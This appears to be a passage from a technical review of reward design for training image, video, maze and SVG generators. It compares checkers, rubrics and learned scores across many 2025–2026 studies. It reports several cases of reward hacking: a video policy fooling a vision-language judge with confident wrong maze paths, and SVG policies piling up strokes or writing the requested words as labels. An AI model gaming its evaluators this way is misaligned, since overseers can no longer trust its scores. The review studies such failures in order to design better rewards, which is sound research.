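A fixed checking procedure is only as accurate as the models it uses. In the original 2023 human study, GenEval agreed with annotators 83 percent of the time, close to the 88 percent agreement between annotators. According to the abstract of *GenEval 2*, the benchmark has since drifted far from human judgement. In *EPIC* (2026), a study of how to steer generators while they sample, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 (83.7 percent) correct. The audit didn't cover pictures that GenEval had passed, so it doesn't measure how often GenEval accepts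 a wrong one.

These mistakes make good generators look worse than they are in a benchmark, and in training they also reward whatever the detector recognises easily. That could be one reason why Hong and colleagues got such plain scenes when they trained Janus-Pro on a detector. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 on GenEval after Flow-GRPO training, while the much newer commercial model GPT-Image-2 scores 0.89 in the comparison in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026). The Boogu developers publish GenEval results "for reference only", because they see a substantial gap between the benchmark and human preference.

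Text readers have a different weakness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, point out that these programs aim to recover the intended word, so they tend to read a letter with a missing stroke as if it were intact. They may also skip badly blurred text. Either error can inflate the reward. In a test on English text in generated images, three standard readers detected none of the malformed characters, and GPT-5 had an F1 score of only 0.17 out of 1. (F1 accounts for both missed characters and false alarms.)

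Zhu and colleagues trained a reader that marks malformed characters. Half of their reward measures whether the words match, and the other half is

$$S_Q = \operatorname{clip}\Big(1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\ 0,\ 1\Big),$$

where $N_a$ is the number of malformed characters and $N_P$ the total. One bad letter among the ten in FRESH BREAD lowers this half from 1 to 0.5. They trained FLUX.1-dev on several versions of the reward, which separates the effect of a better formula from that of a better reader:

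| Training reward | Share of well-formed characters | Match with the requested words |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| Standard reader, edit distance | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| Standard reader, word-by-word matching | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| New reader, word-by-word matching | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| New reader, plus $S_Q$ | 0.988 | 0.719 |

The ordinary text reward greatly improved the shapes of the letters, even though its reader could not detect malformed ones. Presumably the changes that made words legible also improved their letters. Some faults went uncorrected because the reader missed them, but they did not become more common. Word-by-word matching, a more careful criterion, improved only the words, while changing the reader improved the letters as well. Because the new reader also produced the measurements in the table, they may favour the last two rows.

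### Training on several rewards at once

Adding rewards to protect more qualities of an image can lower the scores on those already rewarded. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Flow-OPD*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Trained on the GenEval reward alone, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval. This fell to 0.89 when they added the text reward, 0.82 when they added PickScore and 0.73 when they added DeQA. Text accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.83 over the last two additions. Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from the base model's 0.63 to 0.51.

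Here each set of prompts had its own main reward, so a picture of giraffes never gained from PickScore, unlike the video rewards in which one score could make up for another within a sum. Fang and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting updates, where a change to the network that improves one task can make another worse. More tasks also leave less training for each, but they report that the mixed run had levelled off, which makes a shortage of training a less likely cause.

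Their alternative first trains a separate teacher model on each reward. A student model then generates pictures, and at every denoising step the teacher for that kind of prompt supplies the velocity it would have used. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(t)\,\|v_{\text{student}} - v_{\text{teacher}}\|^2\,\big],$$

where $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the step. The student therefore gets a detailed correction at each step instead of one score per picture. A second term of the same form pulls it towards another teacher, trained on a mixture of DeQA and PickScore. This term works like the KL penalty, except that the anchor is a model trained for attractive pictures rather than the base model.

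The table shows the two trained tasks and five measures that were not part of any reward. The last measure is a grade out of 5 from a Qwen judge.

| Model | GenEval | Text | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | UnifiedReward | HPSv2.1 | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 5.87 | 3.34 | 0.298 | 3.45 |
| GRPO on mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 5.93 | 3.50 | 0.310 | 3.88 |
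| Flow-OPD | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 6.23 | 3.66 | 0.330 | 4.05 |

Flow-OPD nearly matches the specialised teachers on both tasks and has the best held-out scores. Without the second anchor, its aesthetic score was 5.89 and its HPSv2.1 score 0.300, barely above the base model's. Several of these measures were trained on the same kind of human choices as PickScore, which was part of Flow-OPD's training, so they are not fully independent of it. The results include no human ratings.

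The scores also miss some faults. GRPO on mixed rewards beat the base model on all five scores, but Fang and colleagues report that GRPO training often led to monotonous backgrounds and gave different figures in a picture identical features. They also show a picture from another method, DiffusionNFT, that has the requested text and sunset and would have received full marks from a text-recognition program, despite its malformed hands, stray oranges and plastic-looking surface.

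### Mazes, where the reward covers most of the goal

A reward for solving mazes leaves out much less of the task. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind Flow-GRPO) gave a video generator a picture of a maze and trained it to show a ball moving from the start to the exit. They began with a version of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B already trained on videos of solved mazes, because the original model almost never solved one, so there were too few successes to reinforce.

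A tracking program follows the ball through the video, and the reward compares its path with the shortest one:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{exact}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{path}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{maze}}.$$

$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{path}}$ is the share of steps completed before the first mistake. $R_{\text{maze}}$ is the average share of background pixels that still match the first frame, which discourages the policy from changing the walls. Suppose the correct path has ten steps, the ball goes wrong at the seventh, and 95 percent of the background stays the same. The reward is $0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.49$, while a perfect path with the same background match would earn 0.99.

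The appendix compares three rewards on regular, grid-shaped mazes:

| Training reward | Exactly the shortest path | Reached the exit | Steps correct before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Vision-language judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Exact match only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Exact match and partial path | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received the rules and had to decide whether the video solved the maze. Although this criterion was explicit, training on the judge's scores made the video model worse than before. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the policy learned to move the ball smoothly and confidently along plausible but wrong paths. In one example, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches and said it had none. The tracking program checked much the same criterion and gave a useful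 reward. As with the games that could not be played, an explicit criterion was not enough without a reliable way to check it.

In the paper's table, rewarding only exact matches raised the share of perfect solutions from 33.3 to 58.3 percent, and partial credit added only 2.8 points. These results don't support the paper's further conclusion that all-or-nothing rewards taught the model little and that partial credit was critical. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes, in which case partial credit solved two more mazes. Partial credit may matter more on harder tasks, where a group of rollouts is less likely to contain a success. With a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, a group of eight contains at least one success 96 percent of the time. At the starting model's 4.2 percent success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, that falls to 29 percent. The appendix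 doesn't compare the rewards on Sokoban.

The results for mazes and pictures both suggest that a checkable reward is hard to exploit on the property it checks, as long as the checker works, but does nothing to protect other properties. For mazes, the path is most of the goal. Training without the KL penalty still gave 62.5 percent perfect solutions, compared with 66.7 percent at the best penalty weight, and the model reached the exit equally often in both cases. For open-ended pictures, the number of giraffes is a small part of the goal, and training without the penalty severely damaged other aspects of the pictures. The maze study doesn't report how the videos looked without the penalty, so its results show only how well the model solved the mazes.

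Even here, the reward differs from the goal of reaching the exit. Training made paths more direct, but the ball reached the exit about as often as before. The share of perfect solutions rose from 38.9 to 90.3 percent in mazes with traps but fell from 56.9 to 47.9 percent in mazes with curved paths.

The loss is clearer in Sokoban, where perfect solutions rose from 4.2 to 30.6 percent but the share of the background that stayed unchanged fell from 94.1 to 73.0 percent. The paper does not explain the drop. Applied to the average test scores, the reward's weights give a gain of about 0.09 for better paths and a loss of only 0.04 for the altered background, so the total reward would rise even though more of the background changed. The reward included a programmatic check of the background but gave it too little weight.

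## Controlled comparison in vector graphics: one score, a general checklist, a checklist for each prompt

Designers can use a program to count giraffes or follow a ball through a maze, but to judge the quality of a honeybee drawing they need either a learned score or a judge with written criteria. *RULER*, published in September 2026, compares these two options for SVG drawings. It trains the language model Qwen3-8B with the same GRPO settings each time and changes only the reward. One reward combines three common scores, another uses the same general criteria for every request, and the third uses a rubric written for each request.

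### How the rubrics work

Given only the text of the request, Claude Opus 4.6 first draws its own ideal SVG, then writes a rubric of six criteria for judging other drawings of the same thing. The criteria must leave room for different designs, so they can't require particular colours, positions or numbers of parts unless the request does. Each criterion has a guide to what a drawing must show to score 0.9 or more, 0.7 to 0.8, and so on.

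All the rubrics share six headings with fixed weights, and only the content under each heading changes from prompt to prompt. They therefore combine a general checklist with a per-prompt one, and headings such as form and finish cover general faults.

Before training, the judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) scores each ideal drawing against its own rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the drawing scores below 0.9. This check and a format check removed about 4 percent of the 32,000 sampled prompts. The filter ensures that at least one good drawing scores well, but it doesn't test whether a bad drawing could too. Writing the rubrics for the remaining 30,737 prompts cost about $2,000, or 6.5 cents each.

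During training, the policy makes eight drawings for each request. The judge scores every criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 + 4s_4 + 5s_5 + 5s_6}{29},$$

where $s_1$ to $s_6$ are the scores on the six criteria, in the order of the table below. For the request "a honeybee on a honeycomb", the scores of two drawings might look like this (the criteria and scores are invented):

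| Heading | Weight | What the criterion might require | Drawing A | Drawing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 5 | Recognisable as a bee on a honeycomb without a label | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Components | 5 | Stripes, wings and six-sided cells | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Form | 5 | Rounded body and well-proportioned wings | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Composition | 4 | Bee well placed and large enough | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Finish | 5 | Closed outlines and no stray fragments | 0.7 | 0.9 |
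| Style | 5 | Consistent treatment with some visual interest | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.64** | **0.70** |

Drawing B has almost no honeycomb but still gets the higher reward, because its polish makes up for the missing part.

### Agreement with human ratings

The researchers first tested whether written criteria track human judgement of SVG drawings. They collected one drawing for each of 300 prompts from each of three models: Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Ten annotators gave the 900 drawings overall scores from 0 to 100, and three others reviewed the scores and corrected those they found unreasonable.

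| Automatic score | Rank correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs for the same prompt (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Gamma is the share of untied pairs ranked as people ranked them minus the share ranked the other way. A value of 0.76 means that the judge ranked about 88 percent of those pairs as people did, compared with 77 percent for the aesthetic predictor and 76 percent for CLIP.

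These figures support the measure the researchers later used to evaluate their models. They are weaker evidence for the training reward, which used a smaller judge and different criteria for each prompt. The pairs also came from models of very different ability, whereas a training reward has to rank eight drawings by the same policy, and these are probably harder to tell apart. Annotators were also told to consider prompt fidelity, composition, rendering and style, which are much the same qualities as the written criteria, and this would make agreement easier.

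### Results of the three rewards

The tests used 150 icon prompts and 150 illustration prompts. The rubric score in the table is the score, from 0 to 1, that GPT-5-mini gave on the general criteria.

| Test set and training reward | CLIP | Aesthetic predictor | HPS | Rubric score | Code length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Icons** | | | | | |
| None (base model) | 0.266 | 4.42 | 0.234 | 0.395 | 300 |
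| CLIP + aesthetic + HPS | 0.232 | 6.21 | 0.239 | 0.262 | 6,300 |
| General criteria | 0.266 | 4.79 | 0.244 | 0.591 | 300 |
| Per-prompt rubric | 0.269 | 4.87 | 0.247 | 0.683 | 700 |
| **Illustrations** | | | | | |
| None (base model) | 0.244 | 4.31 | 0.233 | 0.432 | 400 |
| CLIP + aesthetic + HPS | 0.196 | 6.70 | 0.235 | 0.464 | 700 |
| General criteria | 0.244 | 4.81 | 0.241 | 0.660 | 700 |
| Per-prompt rubric | 0.249 | 4.86 | 0.246 | 0.693 | 2,000 |

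On icons, training on the combined score led to reward hacking, as judged by the rubric score. The aesthetic score rose sharply while the rubric score fell well below the base model's. This is the run mentioned earlier, in which the policy piled up overlapping strokes. On illustrations, the rubric score rose slightly with the same reward, from 0.432 to 0.464. The CLIP score fell on both sets even though it was part of the reward.

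The finished policy's icon code averaged 6,300 tokens in the test, which is odd because the stated training settings cut every output off at 4,096. Unless this run used a different limit, the reward could not have scored anything past that point in training, and the policy may have been unable to stop repeating itself.

Both rewards with written criteria raised the rubric score a lot. The three conventional scores, which these rewards did not include, stayed level or rose. That is mild evidence against the omission argument, although three scores cover few of the properties that could have worsened. The per-prompt rubric also made the code longer, especially for illustrations. The extra code may have added useful detail, but the results don't show whether it did or just added clutter.

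The per-prompt rubric beat the general criteria by 0.092 on icons and 0.033 on illustrations. The test used the general criteria, so this advantage can't come from training on the test's wording. The printed prompt for the general criteria lists six qualities but calls for one overall score, while the judge gives six separate scores under the per-prompt rubric. If training used that prompt as printed, the two methods differed in both criteria and scoring, so the advantage may not come from tailoring the criteria to each request.

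Changing the rubric writer made less difference. On icons, rubrics written by GPT-5.5 gave a rubric score of 0.646, averaged over five rounds of sampling, compared with 0.662 for rubrics written by Claude. A smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, also improved with the Claude rubrics, from 0.338 to 0.559.

### Vague criteria or bad weights?

The combined score's failure is weaker evidence against vague rewards than it looks, because the switch to written criteria changed two other things. A vision-language judge replaced three scorers built for natural images, and the reward was no longer a sum of numbers on very different scales.

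The scales could matter a lot. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each part of a summed reward is correlated with the advantage that GRPO computes from it:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of part $i$, $\sigma$ is that of the sum, and $X_i$ is the sum of the covariances of part $i$ with the other parts. If the parts are uncorrelated, the correlation reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Suppose that, within a group of drawings, the standard deviations are 0.3 for the aesthetic score, 0.02 for CLIP and 0.01 for HPS. With equal weights, the correlations are about 0.997, 0.07 and 0.03, so CLIP and HPS have almost no effect on training. If the GRPO normalisation is applied to each part separately before summing, all three correlations become $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

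Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. Readability varied more than accuracy, and under ordinary GRPO one model ended up writing simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. An outside judge preferred its translations to the base model's only 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent after separate normalisation. They did not test images. *RULER* reports a weighted combination but not the weights, so the explanation fits the pattern on icons and illustrations but is not established.

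Web graphics provide more direct evidence. In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write HTML and CSS for infographics, with a picture from an image generator as a style reference. Their reward combined six programmatic checks and a visual rubric, each normalised separately. When they kept the same criteria but summed the parts before normalising, the visual score in their evaluation fell from 75.8 to 70.7, while the score for correct text, boundaries and charts hardly changed.

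A single vague score can also work well in vector graphics. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B on SigLIP similarity between the drawing and the request, with a check that the code was valid. The model improved on two measures that weren't in the reward: accuracy on questions about the drawings rose from 0.325 to 0.596, and a judge's score for attributes, positions and counts rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. Replacing SigLIP with a small version of CLIP still gave 0.545 on the questions, though the drawings were less varied. CLIP alone therefore doesn't necessarily cause a collapse, so the aesthetic predictor is the more likely cause in the combined score. However, the base model was very weak, and the researchers had removed text-centred drawings from the training data so that the model couldn't use written words as a shortcut.

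### The same judge with and without a rubric

A fairer test of explicit criteria keeps the same judge and changes only what it scores. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VFIG* with a model that redraws pictures of diagrams as SVG. Gemini 3 Flash gave each result four scores, for whether the required elements were present, how they were laid out, how they were connected, and details such as text and styling. The reward was the average of the four. In a control run, Gemini gave a single score instead.

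| Training reward | Gemini's evaluation | GPT-5.2's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 67.9 | 79.4 |
| One score from Gemini | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Four scores from Gemini, averaged | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Similarity of image features (DINO) | 72.1 | 81.9 |

Separating the criteria helped by 2 to 3 points, but even the single score improved the drawings. Leaving out any one of the four criteria lowered results by 0.8 to 1.9 points, less than replacing them all with one score. Both evaluations use the same four headings as the reward, which favours the run trained on them. Each drawing could also be compared with an original picture, which made judging its quality much less open-ended than when no original exists. Training used a KL penalty, which may have prevented worse failures.

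Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one that measured over-optimisation in language models) made a similar comparison for infographics. They kept the programmatic checks in every run and varied only the visual part of the reward.

| Visual part of the reward | Visual score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 91.0 |
| One overall score from a judge | 68.9 | 89.2 |
| CLIP | 70.5 | 89.1 |
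| Rubric written directly for each prompt | 72.6 | 90.1 |
| Rubric written from a design graph | 75.8 | 90.1 |

The design graph lists the elements of the page, their properties and the relations between them. A model turns these into yes-or-no questions, each about a particular element or relation, and the reward is the share answered yes. Deriving the questions from the graph instead of writing the rubric directly added 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.7 points gained by replacing the overall score with a directly written rubric.

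The overall score did barely better than no visual judge and slightly worse than CLIP. None of these runs collapsed. The programmatic checks probably helped prevent it, though they also miss some faults. On one page by GPT-5.5, a banner covered part of the chart, but the checker still gave the chart full marks because it read the chart's data from the code.

The visual score comes from another per-prompt checklist, averaging about 36 questions, so its format resembles that of the rubric rewards. But it matched people's choices between pairs of pages 81 percent of the time, which gives it some support.

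These two studies suggest that most of the large gap on icons in *RULER*, from 0.262 to 0.683, has some other cause than the vagueness of the combined score. When the judge stays the same, explicit criteria bring moderate gains over an overall score that was already harmless. (A later section covers the same question for photographic images.)

### What people preferred

In *RULER*'s second human study, three annotators compared finished drawings without knowing which model had made them. They divided up 750 pairs, with 150 prompts for each rival model, and each pair got one vote.

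| Rival model | Win rate of the per-prompt rubric model, without ties | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusCoder | 97% | 139 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B (the base model) | 90% | 122 | 14 | 14 |
| OmniSVG | 67% | 93 | 46 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 84 | 43 | 23 |
| VectorFusion | 53% | 73 | 64 | 13 |

Human judges preferred the rubric-trained model's drawings to the base model's in 122 of 150 comparisons, which is the paper's best evidence that training on the rubric improved the drawings. A policy that had only learned to get high scores from Qwen3-VL-8B would be unlikely to win that many. But no one voted on drawings from the models trained on the combined score or the general criteria, so the ranking of the three rewards depends entirely on automatic measures.

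The votes also show that people don't always prefer drawings with higher rubric scores. VectorFusion, which optimises each drawing separately for over an hour, has an average rubric score of 0.56 across the two test sets, against 0.69 for the model trained on per-prompt rubrics. Yet people's votes split 73 to 64, a margin chance could easily produce. If people hardly notice a gap of 0.13, they might not notice the gap of 0.033 between the per-prompt rubric and the general criteria on illustrations.

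That gap is also small compared with the changes between evaluations. The reward comparison sampled one drawing per prompt. When the researchers repeated the evaluation five times for some models, the average icon score of the model trained on per-prompt rubrics fell from 0.683 to 0.662. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.681 to 0.566, a drop far larger than its reported standard deviation of 0.026. They did not repeat the evaluation for the other two rewards, and the five rounds used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. The advantage on icons is larger and therefore more believable.

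Training used no KL penalty with any of the rewards. This keeps the comparison fair, but a penalty would probably have made the combined score's failure less severe, as it did in the GenEval runs of Liu and colleagues.

### A stricter rubric that did worse

The researchers also tried a rubric meant to be harder to satisfy. It had five criteria: a readable overall meaning, legible major components, a subject with a complex enough shape, key internal details, and visible layers. Under the scoring guides, a crude but recognisable drawing should rarely get more than 0.6 on the visual criteria. A sixth item subtracted points for readable text that revealed what the prompt asked for.

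On illustrations, the resulting model had a rubric score of 0.536, compared with 0.693 for the model trained with the standard per-prompt rubric. The policy increasingly wrote words from the request into the drawing, for example as a stylised label. Earlier SVG policies trained with a CLIP reward had used the same shortcut, but here the reward explicitly penalised it.

The size of the penalty may explain why it failed. The five positive criteria have a total weight of 24, and the text item has a weight of −2:

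$$R = \frac{5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 + 5s_4 + 4s_5 - 2t}{24},$$

where $t$ is 1 for clearly readable text that reveals the answer. The most a label can cost is $2/24 \approx 0.083$. If the label makes the meaning easier to read and raises $s_1$ from 0.5 to 0.9, it earns back exactly that much. If it also makes the components seem more legible, the policy comes out ahead. The paper doesn't report the scores for individual items, so this shows only that the shortcut could have paid.

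The wording of the first criterion also allowed this. The criterion is whether a viewer can understand the intended meaning by looking at the image, and a written word can meet that test very well. The standard rubric instead requires the concept to be clear without readable labels, and it counts text shortcuts as a flaw in the finish. The judge is told to score each criterion independently and add no requirements of its own, so it has little reason to mark down a label under a criterion that doesn't mention labels.

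The researchers draw a different lesson, that complementary criteria matter at least as much as strictness. They base this partly on runs that removed two of the six standard criteria at a time:

| Rubric used in training | Rubric score on illustrations |
|---|---|
| All six standard criteria | 0.693 |
| Without concept and components | 0.623 |
| Without finish and style | 0.599 |
| Without form and composition | 0.580 |
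| Stricter rubric with text penalty | 0.536 |
| None (base model) | 0.432 |

Each removal made the results worse, and the stricter rubric did worse than any of them. Removing the criteria for what the drawing shows had the smallest effect. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen3-8B could already match drawings to requests fairly well. But the remaining criteria also mention the requested object, so a rubric that asks for well-shaped bee wings still rewards drawing a bee.

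Losing the finish and style criteria can't fully explain the stricter rubric's score of 0.536, since removing them from the standard rubric left a score of 0.599. The stricter rubric also dropped the criteria for form and composition, called for more complexity and detail, and used harsher scoring guides. The evaluation heavily penalizes readable text, so some of the fall may come directly from the labels. A run that removed only the ban on labels from the standard rubric would show how much of the fall that change caused.

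## Controlled comparison and live votes in text-to-image generation

*RULER* could not rank its three rewards from its human votes. Work on text-to-image models has gone further, with human votes on models trained with different rewards and a live test on Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see pictures from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

### Ten questions for every prompt

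Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, trained two autoregressive image models on per-prompt lists of ten yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reads both text and images, wrote the lists and graded the pictures:

1. It receives the prompt and a shuffled list of aspects, such as object count, colours, lettering and overall quality, and writes ten criteria.
2. It repeats this several times with the aspects in a different order, and the program pools the results.
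3. It picks the ten most important criteria from the pool.
4. During training, it answers yes or no to each criterion for every rollout. The reward is the share of yes answers.

For a scene in a 1940s bar, one criterion is that the neon sign reads "COELE", and another is that the picture has exactly one woman and one neon sign. Other criteria are looser, including one that combines sharpness, realistic pools of light and no artifacts in a single yes-or-no judgment.

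Feng and colleagues compared this reward with several others under the same GRPO settings, using GenEval and DPG-Bench. DPG-Bench checks images generated from long prompts, using questions about their content.

| Training reward | GenEval, 3.8B model | GenEval, 0.5B model | DPG-Bench, 3.8B model | DPG-Bench, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.762 | 0.524 | 81.25 | 78.02 |
| CLIP score | 0.809 | 0.567 | 84.15 | 79.78 |
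| HPSv2 | 0.804 | 0.556 | 84.85 | 80.23 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.800 | 0.573 | 84.06 | 79.69 |
| Sum of scores from *AR-GRPO* | 0.800 | 0.559 | 83.81 | 79.74 |
| Ten criteria per prompt | 0.847 | 0.601 | 86.07 | 81.43 |

The criteria gave the best overall result in every column. However, both benchmarks, like most of the criteria, measure how well a picture follows its prompt. Feng and colleagues did not collect human votes.

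The advantage also depended on the judge. Replacing o4-mini lowered the larger model's GenEval score to 0.812 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 0.796 with the 7B version and 0.791 with the 3B version. With the 7B or 3B judge, the ten explicit criteria did worse than the plain CLIP score.

Even o4-mini miscounts tangled objects in images, such as overlapping zebras or intertwined bicycles. The smaller generator produces many such images, and its counting accuracy stayed at about 0.25 after training, although the rubrics often include counting criteria. The larger generator's counting accuracy rose from 0.456 to 0.613.

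### Questions that depend on other questions

A flat list of questions can give credit for properties of an object that isn't there. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, illustrate their solution with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Gemini 3 Pro turns it into five questions:

| Question | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – |
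| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 |

Suppose the picture shows a red dog on a blue chair. A lenient judge might answer yes to every question except the first, giving a score of 0.8. Under the dependency rule, questions 2 and 5 also fail automatically because there is no cat, so the score is 0.4.

Real prompts from Arena users produced an average of 18 questions each. The training judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9 percent of 1,810 questions. Another candidate, Qwen3-VL-32B, was too lenient to be a good judge, catching only 49 percent of the failures the annotator marked.

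Ban and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on different rewards. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33 percent but lowered the checklist score by about 14 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8 percent but didn't improve PickScore or HPSv3. They therefore combined the checklist with PickScore, normalising each within the group before adding them.

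The table compares the trained models with the base model on 1,000 prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the better picture for each. The last column gives the share of questions passed on a separate set of 310 long, difficult prompts.

| Training reward | Win rate against base model | Questions passed, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.328 |
| ImageReward | 32.8% | 0.331 |
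| HPSv3 | 32.9% | 0.281 |
| Sum of four learned scores | 38.2% | 0.322 |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 0.353 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 60.9% | 0.405 |

The sum of four vague scores did worse than PickScore alone. Adding the checklist improved results, and human votes support this. People preferred the combined model to the base model in 425 of 760 votes (55.9 percent) and to the model trained on PickScore alone in 154 of 274 (56.2 percent). If voters had no preference, a split as uneven as the second would occur about one time in 20. People agreed with Gemini on the winner in all six pairings they judged, but their margins were smaller in five.

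Gemini also compared versions of the checklist. The per-prompt questions won 53.4 percent of comparisons against a fixed list of 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects are present, and 54.2 percent against the same per-prompt questions without the dependency rule. Replacing PickScore with about ten more questions per prompt on aesthetics, which made the whole reward a checklist, lowered the result by only 1.7 points. These margins are small, and nobody collected human votes on these comparisons.

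The combined reward produced pictures less faithful to the prompt than the all-checklist version, which won 60 to 40 on that criterion. Adding the two rewards without normalising them separately also produced more faithful pictures, winning 57 to 43 on faithfulness, although separate normalisation won narrowly overall, with 51.3 percent. The faithfulness figures are rough because Ban and colleagues extracted them from Gemini's written reasoning by keyword search, which failed on 30 to 40 percent of the verdicts.

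### Learning the criteria from people's choices

In both systems, a language model decides which criteria matter, and nothing ensures that people care about the same things. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead select criteria that predict human choices. A model looks at pairs of pictures, explains why people preferred one of them, and turns the explanations into general rules. The reward for picture $x$ and prompt $c$ is

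$$\sum_j w_j\, P(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule } j, x, c),$$

where the probabilities come from a vision-language judge. A regression on 256 pairs sets the weights $w_j$, with a penalty that reduces the weights of redundant rules to zero. The pairs that the rules still rank wrongly then serve as material for new rules.

The resulting list is the same for all prompts, but its contents come from evidence about preferences. Kao and colleagues report that training on it improved results on two prompt-following benchmarks more than training on single learned scores did. They also show HPSv3 failing on a prompt for a conical chef hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the policy added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

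*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing out criteria helps a judge predict human choices. Judges were trained on the same labelled pairs in two ways. One version learned to name the preferred picture directly, while the other learned to write weighted criteria for the prompt, score both pictures from 0 to 4 on each, and choose the one with the higher total. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, writing the criteria raised accuracy from 65.1 to 70.1 percent for a 4-billion-parameter judge and from 66.4 to 70.3 percent for a 9-billion-parameter one. However, the smaller judge did better without criteria on one of three image-editing tests.

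Explicit criteria may not explain all of the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example rubrics after being shown which picture people had preferred, so the judge with criteria also learned from Gemini's explanations.

Kan and colleagues then improved their judge with GRPO, but small reward differences counted as large ones, which eventually made training collapse. They kept training stable by skipping groups whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05.

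### The Arena study

In October 2026, a team from Arena Intelligence, the company behind the website, and the University of California, Los Angeles, published the most complete comparison so far. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model FLUX.2-dev on up to three kinds of reward:

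- **Preference.** A model fitted to about 5 million Arena votes gives each picture an overall score. Parallel runs used PickScore instead.
- **Faithfulness.** A checklist with dependencies, taken from *Arena-T2I Hard*, asks whether everything requested is there.
- **Constraints.** Another checklist asks whether the picture is free of things that the user did not want, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background.

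They normalise each score over the batch and add the results with equal weight:

$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}.$$

The gate $g$ is 1 for prompts that call for strict adherence and 0 for all others. The training method, DiffusionNFT, converts $R$ into a weight between 0 and 1 by comparing each rollout with others for the same prompt. It pulls the policy towards rollouts with a weight above one half and pushes it away from those below.

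The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's picture to the base model's on 1,000 validation prompts. A value of 0.5 means no overall preference. Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the main judge and GPT-5.4 as a check.

| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
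| Faithfulness only (no preference score) | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| … and constraints on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| … and constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| … and detectors that add a bonus | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| … and detectors that veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
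| Average of two trained models | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The two detector rows include the constraints on strict prompts.

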